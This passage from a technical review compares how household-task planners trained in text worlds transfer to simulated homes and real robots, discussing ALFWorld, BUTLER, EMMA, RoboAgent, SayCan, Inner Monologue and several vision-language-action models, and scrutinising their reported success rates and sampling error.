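- If steps fail because 20% of the objects are impossible for this gripper to hold, retrying achieves nothing and the figure stays at 26%.

A text game meets the first assumption automatically when it prints a clear error. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the planner has to notice failures itself. Its 870 household tasks use an oracle controller, a perfect stand-in that removes control errors from the experiment. The oracle finds routes on a map and "picks up" an object by updating its position, so no model has to control an arm. The researchers made some commands fail on purpose, and the planner had to judge what had happened from images taken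 before and after each manipulation.

They tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best completed 50.5% of the tasks in BEHAVIOR's homes and 35.1% in ProcTHOR, a second set of simulated homes. Some of the difficulty comes from reading images, so these scores don't measure planning alone. Still, they show that the tasks are hard even without motor control. A planner must discover what needs doing, for example by finding out which dishes are dirty, and check that each command had its intended effect.

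A written record of what the agent had seen and a check of each result against the expected effect together raised success by 11 to 29 percentage points across two open models and both sets of homes. Neither addition required further training. A 9-billion-parameter model with both additions beat a 27-billion-parameter model without them. Because the record was in words, this is also evidence that text can hold much of what an embodied planner needs to remember.

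Models also often misjudged the end of a task in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of ten current models. None succeeded at any of the eight tasks that required a simulated body to sit down on something. In one of these tasks, Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model approached a couch, issued the action "sit", reported that they were seated and stopped. In a text game, "sit on couch" would have been enough. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in navigation. It cites two evaluations where GPT-6 Astra rivalled or beat earlier methods but struggled to turn correct local judgments into reliable routes and decisions about when to stop.

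Huang and colleagues also measured how success declines over a sequence. In CALVIN, a simulated robot arm has to achieve five goals in a row. Five of the models achieved the first goal in seven or eight of ten sequences. If each goal had an independent 75% chance of success, they would achieve the third in about four sequences out of ten. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5.5 did so in four, Astra in seven, Sol in one and Fable in none. Ten sequences per model is a small sample, but the spread suggests that this formula doesn't fit every model. The difficulty of a goal depends on where the previous one left the objects, and models may also differ in how well they recover. Some attempts failed before the arm moved because the model's control program had a syntax error.

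Retries can add many rounds to a task. In one sequence, Opus 5.5 and the DeepSeek model both achieved all five goals within the limit of 40 rounds, but Opus needed 18 rounds and DeepSeek needed 37. DeepSeek took longer partly because the block it had to stack ended up low again after an attempt to carry it, and retrieving it took eleven rounds. With a limit of 30 rounds, the same behaviour would have counted as a failure.

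### Why a text score can rank planners differently

In most text environments every valid command works, so a planner gains nothing from choosing commands that a robot performs well. Suppose two planners have to fetch a mug. Planner A writes a valid plan 95% of the time and takes a mug from a crowded cupboard, which requires six commands. Planner B writes a valid plan 80% of the time and takes a mug from the open drying rack in the next room, which requires seven.

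If the robot performs most commands with 95% reliability but reaches into the crowded cupboard with only 50%, Planner A's valid plans work 0.95⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 39% of the time, and its overall success rate is 37%. Planner B's valid plans work 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time, for an overall rate of 56%. Planner A's success rate is therefore 19 percentage points lower than Planner B's in the house, although it is 15 points higher in text. Planner A's lead in text grows if the game also rewards short plans.

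Commands given to a real robot differ even more in how often they succeed. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks on a real robot, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in 80% of attempts at tasks that required only grasping and aligning objects, such as nesting one cup in another. For tasks that also required controlling force, such as pulling a cap off a marker, it succeeded in 48%. It never succeeded at tasks that also required releasing and regrasping an object, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. In a text game, "nest cups" and "unscrew cap" would each be one command that always works.

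Models' rankings do reverse between some benchmark tasks. In EmbodiedBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o-mini 62% to 24% on EB-ALFRED's high-level commands but lost 24% to 33% in navigation. Five of the ten current models in the tests by Huang and colleagues scored as follows.

| Model | Planning (157 tasks) | Manipulation (182 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
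| Fable | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4% | 18.7% |

Opus 5.5 was 32 points behind Astra in planning but slightly ahead in manipulation. That lead is uncertain, because each model attempted each task once and the ranking depends on the mix of tasks. If each of the 13 sources of manipulation tasks had counted equally, Gemini 4 Argon would have overtaken Opus. The safer conclusion is that Astra's large advantage in planning gave it no advantage in manipulation. Similarly, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied in planning but were 29 points apart in manipulation.

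Neither benchmark compares plans for the same task in text and on a robot. Huang and colleagues' planning tasks mix visual, textual and symbolic feedback, and their manipulation tasks also test how well a model directs a robot arm. A cleaner test would have several planners write plans for the same household tasks, score the plans in a text environment, and then run each plan through the same controller on the same robot.

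## Transfer from text worlds to simulated homes

ALFWorld has text and 3D versions of each home, so researchers can use it to test whether skills learned in text carry over to an embodied environment. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent, BUTLER, on household tasks in text and then had it perform them in the 3D homes using camera images. This is still one of the most direct tests of such transfer.

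### The same homes in words and in 3D

ALFWorld has 120 rooms, divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The text version of each room has the same furniture and objects as the 3D one.

The 3,553 training tasks fall into six types. The simplest is to find an object and put it somewhere. Three others add a step before the object is put down, which is to clean it, heat it or cool it. The remaining two are to examine an object under a lamp and to put away two objects of the same kind. The researchers left out ALFRED's tasks that involve slicing food or using a portable container such as a bowl.

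The held-out tests consist of 140 "seen" tests, set in rooms from the training tasks with the objects rearranged, and 134 "unseen" tests, set in rooms the agent has never been in. The unseen tests better measure whether the agent has learned anything general about homes.

Even the 3D version of ALFWorld has no robot arm. The agent moves by steps and turns, but to pick up a spoon it only has to mark the spoon's pixels in the camera image, and the simulator completes the pickup. ALFWorld can therefore test whether a text policy still works when the agent has to deal with camera images, distances and object sizes, but it can't test grasping.

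### How BUTLER works

BUTLER has a text policy, a state estimator and a controller. Suppose its goal is to put a clean spoon in a drawer, and it is standing in front of a countertop.

1. The state estimator finds objects in the camera image with a detector that recognises 73 kinds. A template turns the result into a sentence such as "On the countertop 2, you see a spoon 1, and a mug 1."
2. The policy reads this sentence together with the goal, the list of places in the room and its recent observations. It writes "take spoon 1 from countertop 2".
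3. The controller passes the detector's outline of the spoon to the simulator, which puts the spoon in the agent's hand.
4. A template reports the result, and the policy writes "go to sinkbasin 1".
5. The controller looks up the sink on a map that it has had from the start, calculates the shortest route and issues the steps and turns one after another. It doesn't correct the route on the way.

Only the policy was trained in text. The detector was trained on 50,000 labelled images of ALFRED's training rooms, and the researchers programmed the controller. "Zero-shot transfer" to the 3D homes therefore applies only to the policy, because the rest of the system was made for those homes.

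The policy learned to imitate a rule-based expert through DAgger, a method that lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in the situations the learner reaches. The expert chooses every action at first, and its share falls to 1% over 50,000 attempts. An agent that only copies recorded demonstrations sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because the expert seldom makes any. Such an agent, trained on an equal number of demonstrations, completed 5% of the unseen tasks in the 3D homes, compared with BUTLER's 10%.

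BUTLER can also recover from a failed command by trying up to five alternatives in order until one works. This raised its score on the unseen tasks in the text world from 22% to 37%.

### Where the successes are lost

Shridhar and colleagues ran the text-trained policy under four conditions. The first was the text game. In the second, the policy acted in the 3D homes with oracle components, which identified every object correctly and teleported the agent to its chosen destination. The third used the real detector and navigator. The fourth kept these but replaced the template goals with goals written by people.

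The first row below gives results in unseen rooms for one agent trained on all six task types. The other rows are for agents each trained on one type.

| Tasks | Tests | Text | 3D, oracle components | 3D, real components | 3D, real components, people's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six types, one agent | 134 | 35% | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Put an object somewhere | 24 | 50% | 31% | 24% | 10% |
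| Examine under a lamp | 18 | 39% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean, then put away | 31 | 74% | 41% | 22% | 22% |
| Heat, then put away | 23 | 83% | 60% | 16% | 5% |
| Cool, then put away | 21 | 91% | 27% | 19% | 17% |
| Put away two objects | 17 | 65% | 29% | 8% | 0% |

The agent trained on everything scores 9 points lower in the 3D homes with oracle components than in the text worlds. It reads sentences from similar templates and uses the same commands in both, so the main difference is the physics. The researchers illustrate the problem with the pot mentioned earlier, which is too large for the microwave. They also blame misdetected objects and collisions for this loss, but an oracle that worked as they describe would have neither.

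When real components replaced the oracle detector and the oracle navigator, performance fell another 16 points, the largest drop in the sequence. The experiment replaced both at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the drop each one caused. A run with the oracle detector and the real navigator would have separated their effects.

Fairly reliable components can still produce a loss of this size. If a task takes ten commands and each has an independent 9% chance of being ruined by a detection or navigation error, about 39% of the otherwise successful attempts survive, which is enough to reduce the success rate from 26% to 10%. Similarly, a 3% chance of a physical mismatch at each command would account for the earlier drop from 35% to 26%. Real mismatches are less evenly spread, because a pot that doesn't fit will fail every time.

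The drop from 10% to 3% came from the wording of the goals, not from bodies. The goals people wrote contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the training goals lacked, such as "chill" and "rag". The researchers tested these goals only with real components, so the table doesn't show how much the wording alone would have lowered the success rate in text.

The specialised agents lose about half their successes when they move from text to simulation with oracle components, seemingly because of the physics, while the agent trained on everything lost only a quarter. If each task type is weighted by its number of tests, the specialised agents would together complete 68% of the tasks in text, 35% with oracle components and 16% with real ones.

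Much of this difference is probably an artefact of how the researchers chose the agents. They trained eight copies for each type, and the table shows the copy that did best on the text version of the tests. With only 17 to 31 tests per type, the best copy's score is partly luck, which doesn't carry over to the 3D homes. In a separate experiment they chose the copies by training score, and the same weighting then gives 52% in text. From that baseline, the specialised agents would lose about a third of their successes to physics, which is much closer to the other agent's loss. The agent trained on everything scored about the same in text with both selection methods (35% and 37%), so its sequence of losses is more reliable.

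The losses also differ by task. In heating tasks, agents kept most of their success with oracle components but lost it when they had to see and navigate. In cooling tasks, success had already fallen from 91% to 27% with oracle components. The samples are small, but the difference is large and suggests that no single figure describes how well a text policy transfers. Transfer depends on which physical details the game left out and whether they affect the task.

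### Training in text or in the homes

If the text game has the wrong physics, an agent might do better by training in the 3D homes from the start. Shridhar and colleagues compared three training regimes of 50,000 attempts each, including a mixed regime that used the text game for 75% of attempts and the 3D homes for the rest. They then tested all three agents in the 3D homes with oracle components.

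| Training | Unseen rooms | Seen rooms | Attempts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 34.3% | 27.1% | 6.1 |
| 3D homes only | 23.1% | 33.6% | 0.9 |
| Mixed | 23.1% | 21.4% | 0.7 |

The researchers conclude that text training generalises better, while an agent trained in the 3D homes quickly overfits to the rooms it knows. The percentages for unseen rooms correspond to 46 and 31 successes out of 134. With so few tests, each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, from

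√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of tests. The standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points if we treat the two results as independent. The text-trained agent's lead of 11 points therefore has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 22 points. In the seen rooms, the other agent's lead of 6 points has an interval from about −4 to 17, so it could easily be chance.

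The true uncertainty is larger because these are peak scores. The researchers tested each agent repeatedly during training and report its highest result on each set of tests. If an agent's real success rate is 25% throughout and it takes ten independent tests of 134 tasks, its best result will be about 31% on average. Reporting the peak inflates the scores of both regimes, but more so for an agent whose results fluctuate more.

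Another pair of figures in the same paper shows how much the procedure matters. The text-trained agent in the decomposition above, also tested with oracle components, scored 26% in unseen rooms and 37% in seen ones. Both scores are about three points higher than those of the agent trained in the 3D homes. The two experiments chose and scored their agents differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But apparently similar agents differ by 8 to 10 points between the experiments, nearly as much as the effect in question.

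Both agents learned from text, so the comparison also isn't between words and images. The agent trained in the 3D homes teleported between places and had a perfect detector that described the scene to it in sentences. The training differed only in the world behind the text. Experts that act in the 3D homes often fail for physical reasons, so an agent that learns there has worse examples to imitate. The researchers suggest this as part of the explanation for the advantage of training in text, which would then come partly from having a more reliable expert.

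BUTLER completed 10.1% of the tasks in unseen rooms. Otherwise similar agents that received the output of an image network instead of sentences completed 6.0% or 4.5%, depending on the network. The better of these agents completed only five or six fewer tasks than BUTLER out of 134, which is within the sampling error.

The mixed agent did worse than the text-only agent in both kinds of room. This casts some doubt on a common plan, which is to learn the tasks in text with less compute and then pick up the physics from some practice in the 3D homes. But the mixed agent switched between the two worlds throughout training, so it didn't test this plan directly. Shridhar and colleagues leave a separate final stage of training in the 3D homes to future work.

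The advantage in speed is much more certain. At these rates, 50,000 attempts take a little over two hours in text and more than fifteen in the 3D homes. The experiment gave each regime the same number of attempts, so with equal time the text agent could have practised almost seven times as much. The safest reading is that, with perfect sensing and navigation, a policy trained in text did about as well in new 3D rooms as one trained in 3D, and possibly better, after far less training time. BUTLER transferred knowledge of tasks, such as washing a spoon before putting it away or searching one drawer after another.

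### Using the text version as a teacher

BUTLER translates every image into a sentence before it can act, so the policy never receives anything the detector misses. *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the paired worlds to train EMMA, a vision-language model that acts directly from images. EMMA learns from a language model that receives only text.

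EMMA started from InstructBLIP, an existing vision-language model. The researchers first trained it to copy about 15,000 demonstrations by a rule-based expert. They then gave it up to twelve rounds of teaching, which worked like this:

1. EMMA attempts a task from images, for at most 30 steps.
2. Software reads the simulator's internal records for each step (which objects are in view, how they are arranged and what the agent is holding) and writes the equivalent text observation.
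3. One copy of the language model, acting as a critic, reads this record of the attempt and writes down what went wrong. It might point out that the agent examined the same stove burner five times without ever heating the mug.
4. A second copy reads the criticism and the text observations, and proposes a better command for each step.
5. Training makes EMMA more likely to write the proposed command, and less likely to write its own, when it sees the same image.

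The last step trained only a small layer that connects EMMA's image encoder to its language model.

EMMA completed 82% of the 134 unseen tasks from images, while InstructBLIP trained only on demonstrations completed 22%. This 60-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, unlike the difference between BUTLER's training regimes. EMMA also came fairly close to Reflexion, a text-only agent similar to EMMA's teacher, which scored 91% in the text version.

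Goals written by people lowered the scores of EMMA and Reflexion much less than they had lowered BUTLER's. On these goals, EMMA scored 68% and Reflexion 78%, while the model trained only on demonstrations fell to 1%. Reflexion could already understand unfamiliar wording, and Yang and colleagues think EMMA acquired some of this ability through its teacher.

The comparison leaves open which tasks the teaching rounds used. The paper says that EMMA generalises to new tasks without further guidance, but it doesn't state clearly that the teacher never corrected EMMA on the 134 test tasks. The learning curves plot EMMA's success in each round next to the teacher's, and the teacher improves by retrying tasks it has failed. If EMMA practised on the test tasks, 82% measures how well it learned them and overstates how well it would do in a new home.

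It is also unclear whether the text mattered, because EMMA, unlike the model that scored 22%, both learned from a language model and had its own mistakes corrected. BUTLER's results had already shown that correction helps a good deal, whoever provides it. Yang and colleagues showed that removing the critic made EMMA considerably worse, so the quality of the advice mattered. But they didn't try a version in which an expert working directly in the 3D homes corrected EMMA's mistakes.

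EMMA again gained knowledge of tasks from text, this time linked to images. Its ability to see came from InstructBLIP's earlier training on pictures and from practice in the 3D homes. It learned nothing about movement, since it still writes commands such as "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" and the simulator carries them out. The method also needs an accurate record of the state of the world. In a real kitchen, no software has a record of what is actually in every drawer, so a state estimator would have to write the teacher's observations, which would include its errors.

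### Trained on images, tested in text

If the text and 3D versions pose the same planning problem, planning skill should also transfer from images to text. Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026) tested this in *RoboAgent* with a small, 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The model acts as a scheduler, choosing what to find out or do next. It then calls itself to suggest where an object might be, check whether the object is in view, describe the object's state, choose commands, or explain why the last command failed.

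The model trained on images from ALFRED's training tasks. The simulator's internal records supplied the right answer for each role, so the model could learn from a mistake in one role even if the whole attempt failed.

RoboAgent completed 77.6% of ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks from images. In the text version, the roles that had processed images received text descriptions instead, and RoboAgent completed 94.0% without further training. The difference of 22 tasks is well beyond the sampling error. Because only the input changed, this is a fairly clean estimate of how much relying on images lowers this agent's success rate.

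| Agent | Text, unseen rooms | Images, unseen rooms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTLER (2020) | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
| GPT-4o, without training on these tasks | 83.6% | 24.0% | 60 points |
| RoboAgent (2026) | 94.0% | 77.6% | 16 points |

The text version of ALFWorld now leaves little room for improvement. RoboAgent failed only 8 of the 134 tasks, and several text-only agents in the same comparison score close to 90%. The version with images is harder, and most of the other trained vision-language models that Xu and colleagues list score between 17% and 36% on it.

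How much poor vision hurts an agent depends on how much of the searching its commands do for it. GPT-4o's row suggests that a model can know how to do household tasks and still fail because it can't see well enough. But in the EmbodiedBench tests described earlier, the same model scored about 56% on ALFRED tasks with images and did just as well without them. The two benchmarks use the same simulator but different commands. EmbodiedBench accepts "find an apple", which does the searching for the agent. In ALFWorld, the agent has to go from one cupboard or counter to the next and notice the apple when it comes into view.

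RoboAgent also bears on the question that EMMA left open. When trained only to copy demonstrations, it completed 44.8% of the tasks from images. Adding corrections of its own attempts, along with some rewording of the training data, raised this to 73.1%. Rewording the demonstrations without using its own attempts had not helped (41.8%), so most of the gain came from the corrections. These were drawn from the simulator's records and an expert's plans, without a language model acting in a parallel text world. RoboAgent and EMMA are different models with different training, but this result suggests that much of EMMA's gain could have come from having its mistakes corrected, whether or not the teacher worked from text.

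### Other homes and other tasks

The results above all come from homes in one simulator, and RoboAgent did much worse elsewhere. It completed 22.3% of the tasks in EmbodiedBench's Habitat homes, which have different objects, commands and kinds of task. GPT-4o completed 59.0% of the same tasks without special training, although RoboAgent had beaten it on both sets of ALFRED tasks. GPT-4o scored about the same in the two sets of EmbodiedBench homes, so the Habitat tasks aren't simply harder. In a text benchmark built on a third simulator, RoboAgent reached 22.1% of the subgoals and GPT-4 reached 37.4%.

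RoboAgent's success rate did not fall when its input changed from images to text, but it fell by more than half in another simulator. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific to ALFRED's tasks and commands. The same may be true of BUTLER and EMMA, which were tested in "unseen" rooms that had new layouts but the same kinds of furniture, six task types and commands.

In *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to less similar tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model in one lightweight simulator at a time, then evaluated it on benchmarks with quite different content. One simulator was ALFWorld, where the model received images as observations and acted through text.

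Bredis and colleagues report a relative gain of 50% on BALROG, a set of video games that require many steps of play. The score rose from 3.9% to 6.0%, and results varied by about one percentage point between repeated runs. In single runs, scores for planning a route through a filmed space rose from 30.9% to 32.5%, and scores for judging relative directions fell slightly. The small gain on BALROG may reflect some general ability to keep pursuing a goal over many turns. Although the paper's full title mentions "real-world success", none of these tests involves controlling a body, and Bredis and colleagues list robots with continuous control as untested.

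In *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 179 visual puzzles, games and navigation tasks, models trained on a narrow category of tasks sometimes got worse at other categories, while models trained on a varied one tended to improve on them. Adding captions to the images improved learning in every environment where the researchers tried it, and observations and rules mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. Designers can therefore use text without building a separate text world, by describing the scene in words while the agent also looks at it.

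### Instructions paired with arm movements

None of the agents above learned to move an arm. *Qwen-VLA* (Wang, Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used training data without images to help teach a model to do this. The model is a VLA with two main parts: a vision-language model that takes in the images and the instruction, and an action decoder, a second network that generates the robot's movements. When training begins, the vision-language model has already learned from a huge amount of data, while the decoder starts from random values.

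The researchers therefore trained the decoder on its own first. Given an instruction, such as "Place the apple into the container", and a sentence describing the robot, it had to produce a complete arm movement without any visual input.

A program generated most of the variety in this data. It applied templates for six kinds of movement, including picking and placing, pushing, pulling and swapping two objects, to six models of robot arm. For each combination, it picked random positions within the arm's reach, and a motion planner calculated a collision-free path between them. This produced about 7.2 million movements, totaling more than 14,000 hours. The program didn't simulate physics or draw scenes, so an object such as an apple existed only as a word and a position.

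The decoder can learn from such data what picking and placing usually looks like as a sequence of arm positions, and how this differs between arms, but not where an apple is. Later training stages added images, which the model can use to work out where to aim.

The researchers tested whether the first stage helped by varying its data and measuring success on simulated tabletop tasks after the later training.

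| Data in the stage without images | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the stage left out) | 60.9% |
| Movements of real robots, with the images removed | 51.0% |
| Generated movements | 64.1% |
| About 20% generated and 80% real | 71.1% |

The best mixture added 10 points, but real movements alone made the final model 10 points worse than skipping the stage. The researchers attribute this to generated data covering more kinds of instruction and real data keeping the movements physically plausible. The benefit was greatest when the stage lasted 2,000 training steps and had disappeared at 40,000, by which point the decoder had begun to memorise particular movements. The researchers chose the best settings by their scores on these same tasks, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on others.

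Including images in this first stage lowered success from 60.4% to 57.6% in the one setting where they compared the two. They suggest that a decoder given images relies on visual cues and learns less about how words relate to movements. This resembles the argument for text games, that an agent learns one part of a problem better when another part is missing.

But this training leaves out perception, and the decoder learns movement. The data contains no rooms to search or closed doors, and no action affects a later one. The result shows that training on language without images can improve how a simulated arm moves, which is the one kind of transfer that ALFWorld could not test. It provides no evidence that planning learned in a text world helps a robot.

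*Qwen-VLA* also reports tests on a real two-armed robot. The pretrained model succeeded in 83.6% of attempts at familiar tasks, compared with 48.5% for a model with the same design but no pretraining. Most of that pretraining consisted of robot recordings with images, and the researchers didn't repeat the comparison on the real robot with only the text stage removed.

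## Connecting text to sensing and movement

To work in a body, a planner that reads and writes only text needs a state estimator to put sensor measurements into words and a controller to turn the planner's words into movement. BUTLER lost more than half of its remaining successes when real components replaced perfect stand-ins for these two parts.

Both connections lose information. Suppose a mug stands on a counter with its handle against the wall. The state estimator outputs "there is a mug on the counter", which omits the handle, and the planner outputs "take mug", which omits where to grip. A controller that receives only those two words may miss, but one with its own camera can find the handle in the image and needs the words only to identify the object. Most of the systems below have such a controller, so their sentences can omit many details without harm.

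### Giving orders to a learned controller

In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Jiang, Gu and colleagues trained two policies to rearrange objects on a simulated table. The high-level policy picks a sentence describing how two objects should be placed, and the low-level policy takes five actions to make it true. Each action pushes one object in one of eight directions, so neither policy controls the joints of an arm. The tasks include sorting objects around a central one and ordering them by colour. The high-level policy receives a reward only when every condition of the task holds at once.

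The low-level policy earns a reward when an action makes its instruction true, which rarely happens early in training. The researchers therefore reused its failures:

1. The policy receives an instruction, such as to put the red ball behind the blue cube.
2. It pushes the red ball, which ends up to the left of a green cube. The instruction is still false, so the reward is zero.
3. A program that can describe the scene lists sentences that are now true, including one about the red ball being left of the green cube.
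4. The training software stores a copy of the attempt with that sentence as the instruction and a reward of 1.
5. The policy learns from both copies. It now has an example of how to put a ball to the left of a cube.

Without this relabelling, rewards were much rarer and the policy did considerably worse.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the sentences themselves helped by giving the low-level policy the same instructions in other forms. One was a list of numbers that didn't keep the words as separate parts, although software could reconstruct the sentence from it perfectly. In the hardest test, they trained the policy without any instruction that had "red" in its first half. The table gives the average number of instructions completed in 100 steps.

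| Form of the instruction | Training instructions | New instructions with "red" in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Numbers encoding the whole sentence | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Random baseline | 0.1 | 0.2 |

This comparison is well controlled because both forms carry the same information and the policies received the same feedback. A policy that reads separate words can combine what it learned about "red" from the second half of sentences with what it learned about the first half.

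Another comparison represented each instruction with its own number instead of a sentence. When there were few instructions, the numbers worked as well as sentences or better. They did worse than sentences as the set grew from 600 instructions to more than 10,000, but the added instructions were only paraphrases, which a designer using numbers wouldn't need.

The high-level policy in Jiang and colleagues' system benefited little from language. It chose from a fixed list of 80 sentences, or 240 in the more varied scenes, and could have chosen from numbered options instead. The complete system solved all three main tasks. A single policy without levels solved two, and HIRO, a method in which the high-level policy sets a target state rather than a sentence, solved none. But Jiang and colleagues' system also got extra feedback during training from a program that could check any sentence against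 the scene, and that feedback may explain its advantage over HIRO.

### Weighing usefulness against the chance of success

A language model can write sensible next steps without knowing what the robot in front of it can do. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with SayCan, which ran on a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a library of learned skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". SayCan gives every skill a score:

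score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the request and the steps so far) × P(the skill will succeed from the current state)

The language model supplies the first probability by rating how likely each skill's description is as the next line of the plan. The second comes from a value function, a neural network that takes the camera image and the skill's description as input. It was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward it predicts is an estimate of the probability of success and, in effect, of the skill's affordance.

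Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help. The robot is facing an apple, and no sponge is in view. Three of its skills might score as follows, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Skill | Useful next step | Will succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The language model alone would have the robot try to pick up a sponge that isn't in view, and the value function alone would rate finding a sponge and picking up the apple almost equally. The product of the two scores is highest for "find a sponge". SayCan adds that line to the plan, the robot carries it out, and the scoring starts again. With the sponge in view, "pick up the sponge" might have an 80% chance of being useful and a 75% chance of succeeding, and its score of 0.60 would be the highest.

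People judged separately whether each plan was right and whether the robot carried it out.

| Setting | Plan was right | Robot completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot learned its skills (101 requests) | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen (101 requests) | 81% | 60% |
| Tasks with drawers (21 requests) | 100% | 33% |

The language plans transferred to the real kitchen better than the movements did. The quality of the planning hardly changed, but the share of good plans that the robot completed fell from about 88% to 74%. In tasks involving drawers, every plan was correct, but two thirds of the attempts failed.

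Removing the value function reduced planning success in the mock kitchen from 84% to 67%. Success fell from 64% to 18% on requests that began with the task partly done, although there were only 11 of these, and stayed at 93% on requests that spelled out the steps. In this controlled comparison, the value function's estimates helped most when the right step depended on the current scene.

SayCan's score covers only the next skill. In the earlier example of a crowded cupboard and an open drying rack, "go to cupboard" and "go to drying rack" are both easy, so SayCan's score does not favor the rack. The low chance of getting a mug out of the cupboard affects the score only once the robot is there.

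### Reporting results in words

SayCan's language model never receives a description of the scene. It gets the request and a list of the skills chosen so far, and a skill stays on that list even if it failed. The value function may then give the next skill a low score, but the language model gets no information about why.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added written feedback after each step. One kind stated whether the skill had succeeded, and another listed the objects in view. On a real table, a robot had ten attempts each at finishing a stack of blocks and sorting food from condiments. The researchers added small random errors to its movements.

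| What the planner received | Success |
|---|---|
| A list of objects, once at the start | 20% |
| An updated list of objects | 45% |
| Reports of success or failure | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

The two kinds of feedback corrected different mistakes. When one block hid another, the initial list left out the hidden block, so the plan did too. An updated list corrected this, but the planner repeated a missed grasp only when it was told that the grasp had failed.

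In SayCan's kitchen, people sometimes interfered to make skills fail. Reporting whether each skill had succeeded raised the overall success rate from 31% to 49%, and adding lists of objects raised it to 60%. People wrote those lists, so the 60% figure assumes a perfect state estimator. The tabletop result is better evidence for a complete system because software produced both kinds of feedback there.

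Feedback in words can also be wrong. If the success detector misses a success, the robot repeats a finished step, and if it misses a failure, the planner continues as if the step had worked. Some facts reach the planner only if a person supplies them. In one demonstration, the researchers made a purple block too heavy for the robot to lift. After the robot failed and a person typed that the block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

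### Finer wording

The instruction "pick up the can" leaves the whole movement to the controller. A designer can instead have the planner write smaller steps, which give the controller more guidance but are harder to choose correctly.

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses lower-level phrases, such as "move arm forward" and "close gripper". At each step, a VLA with 55 billion parameters takes the task and the camera image and outputs one of these phrases. It then uses the phrase, along with the task and the image, to produce the movement. The model infers the speed and exact direction from the image, because the phrase doesn't specify them.

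These phrases let different tasks share training data. Picking up a can and pouring from a cup have little in common as sentences, but the arm moves the same way until it has hold of the object. People labelled these movements unreliably because they misjudged directions from the camera's angle and disagreed about where one movement ended. A program therefore compared the arm's recorded positions, dropped the small changes and named the large ones, which produced more than 2,500 phrases.

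RT-H did 15% better than RT-2, an earlier VLA that goes directly from the task to the movement. Because RT-H kept RT-2's design and training procedure, the gain probably comes from the added phrases. A person can also correct the robot by replacing "move arm forward" with "move arm left". With this human help, the robot succeeded almost every time. Generating the phrase first doubles the computing time for each movement unless the model prepares the next phrase in advance.

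*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses larger steps and pairs two models that both receive camera images. The high-level model takes instructions from a person and writes a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The low-level one, a VLA called π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, turns the command into movement. The high-level model writes a new command every second, or immediately when the person speaks, so it needs no separate success detector. If the lettuce has slipped, the next image shows it back on the board, and the model can repeat the command.

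Recordings of robots contain few natural requests, so the researchers generated requests to fit the recorded actions. They cut the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds, showed a vision-language model an image and a label such as "pick up KitKat", and asked it what a person might have said beforehand. One answer was "Can you get me something sweet?" Jiang and colleagues also added instructions to behaviour after the fact, but their instructions described the result of the behaviour rather than a plausible reason for it.

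Shi and colleagues report that the system completed tasks and followed people's wishes better than a single VLA did. Because the high-level model receives the image, it can connect "that's not trash" to the object the robot is reaching for. A later model from the same company, π0.5, plans subtasks itself. *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026) credits this planning with better performance on long tasks and in new settings.

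### Learning from words that the robot never writes

*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) uses even more detailed sentences, such as "move left 5 cm", but only for training. A program writes them by adding up the movement of the robot's hand over a short period, rounding it to whole centimetres and filling in a template. The vision-language part of the model learns to predict these sentences, while a smaller network learns the exact movements. When the robot runs, only the smaller network produces output, using the larger part's internal representation of the images and the instruction. It can update the movement 25 times a second, which would be impossible if the model had to write a sentence before each update.

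The purpose was to control unfamiliar robots, using instructions such as "move left 5 cm" that mean the same on every arm, unlike numbers for joint angles. Without further training, the researchers tested the model on three robot arms it had not encountered, with two tasks per arm and 20 attempts per task. It succeeded in more than half of the attempts, about twice the rate of the best alternative.

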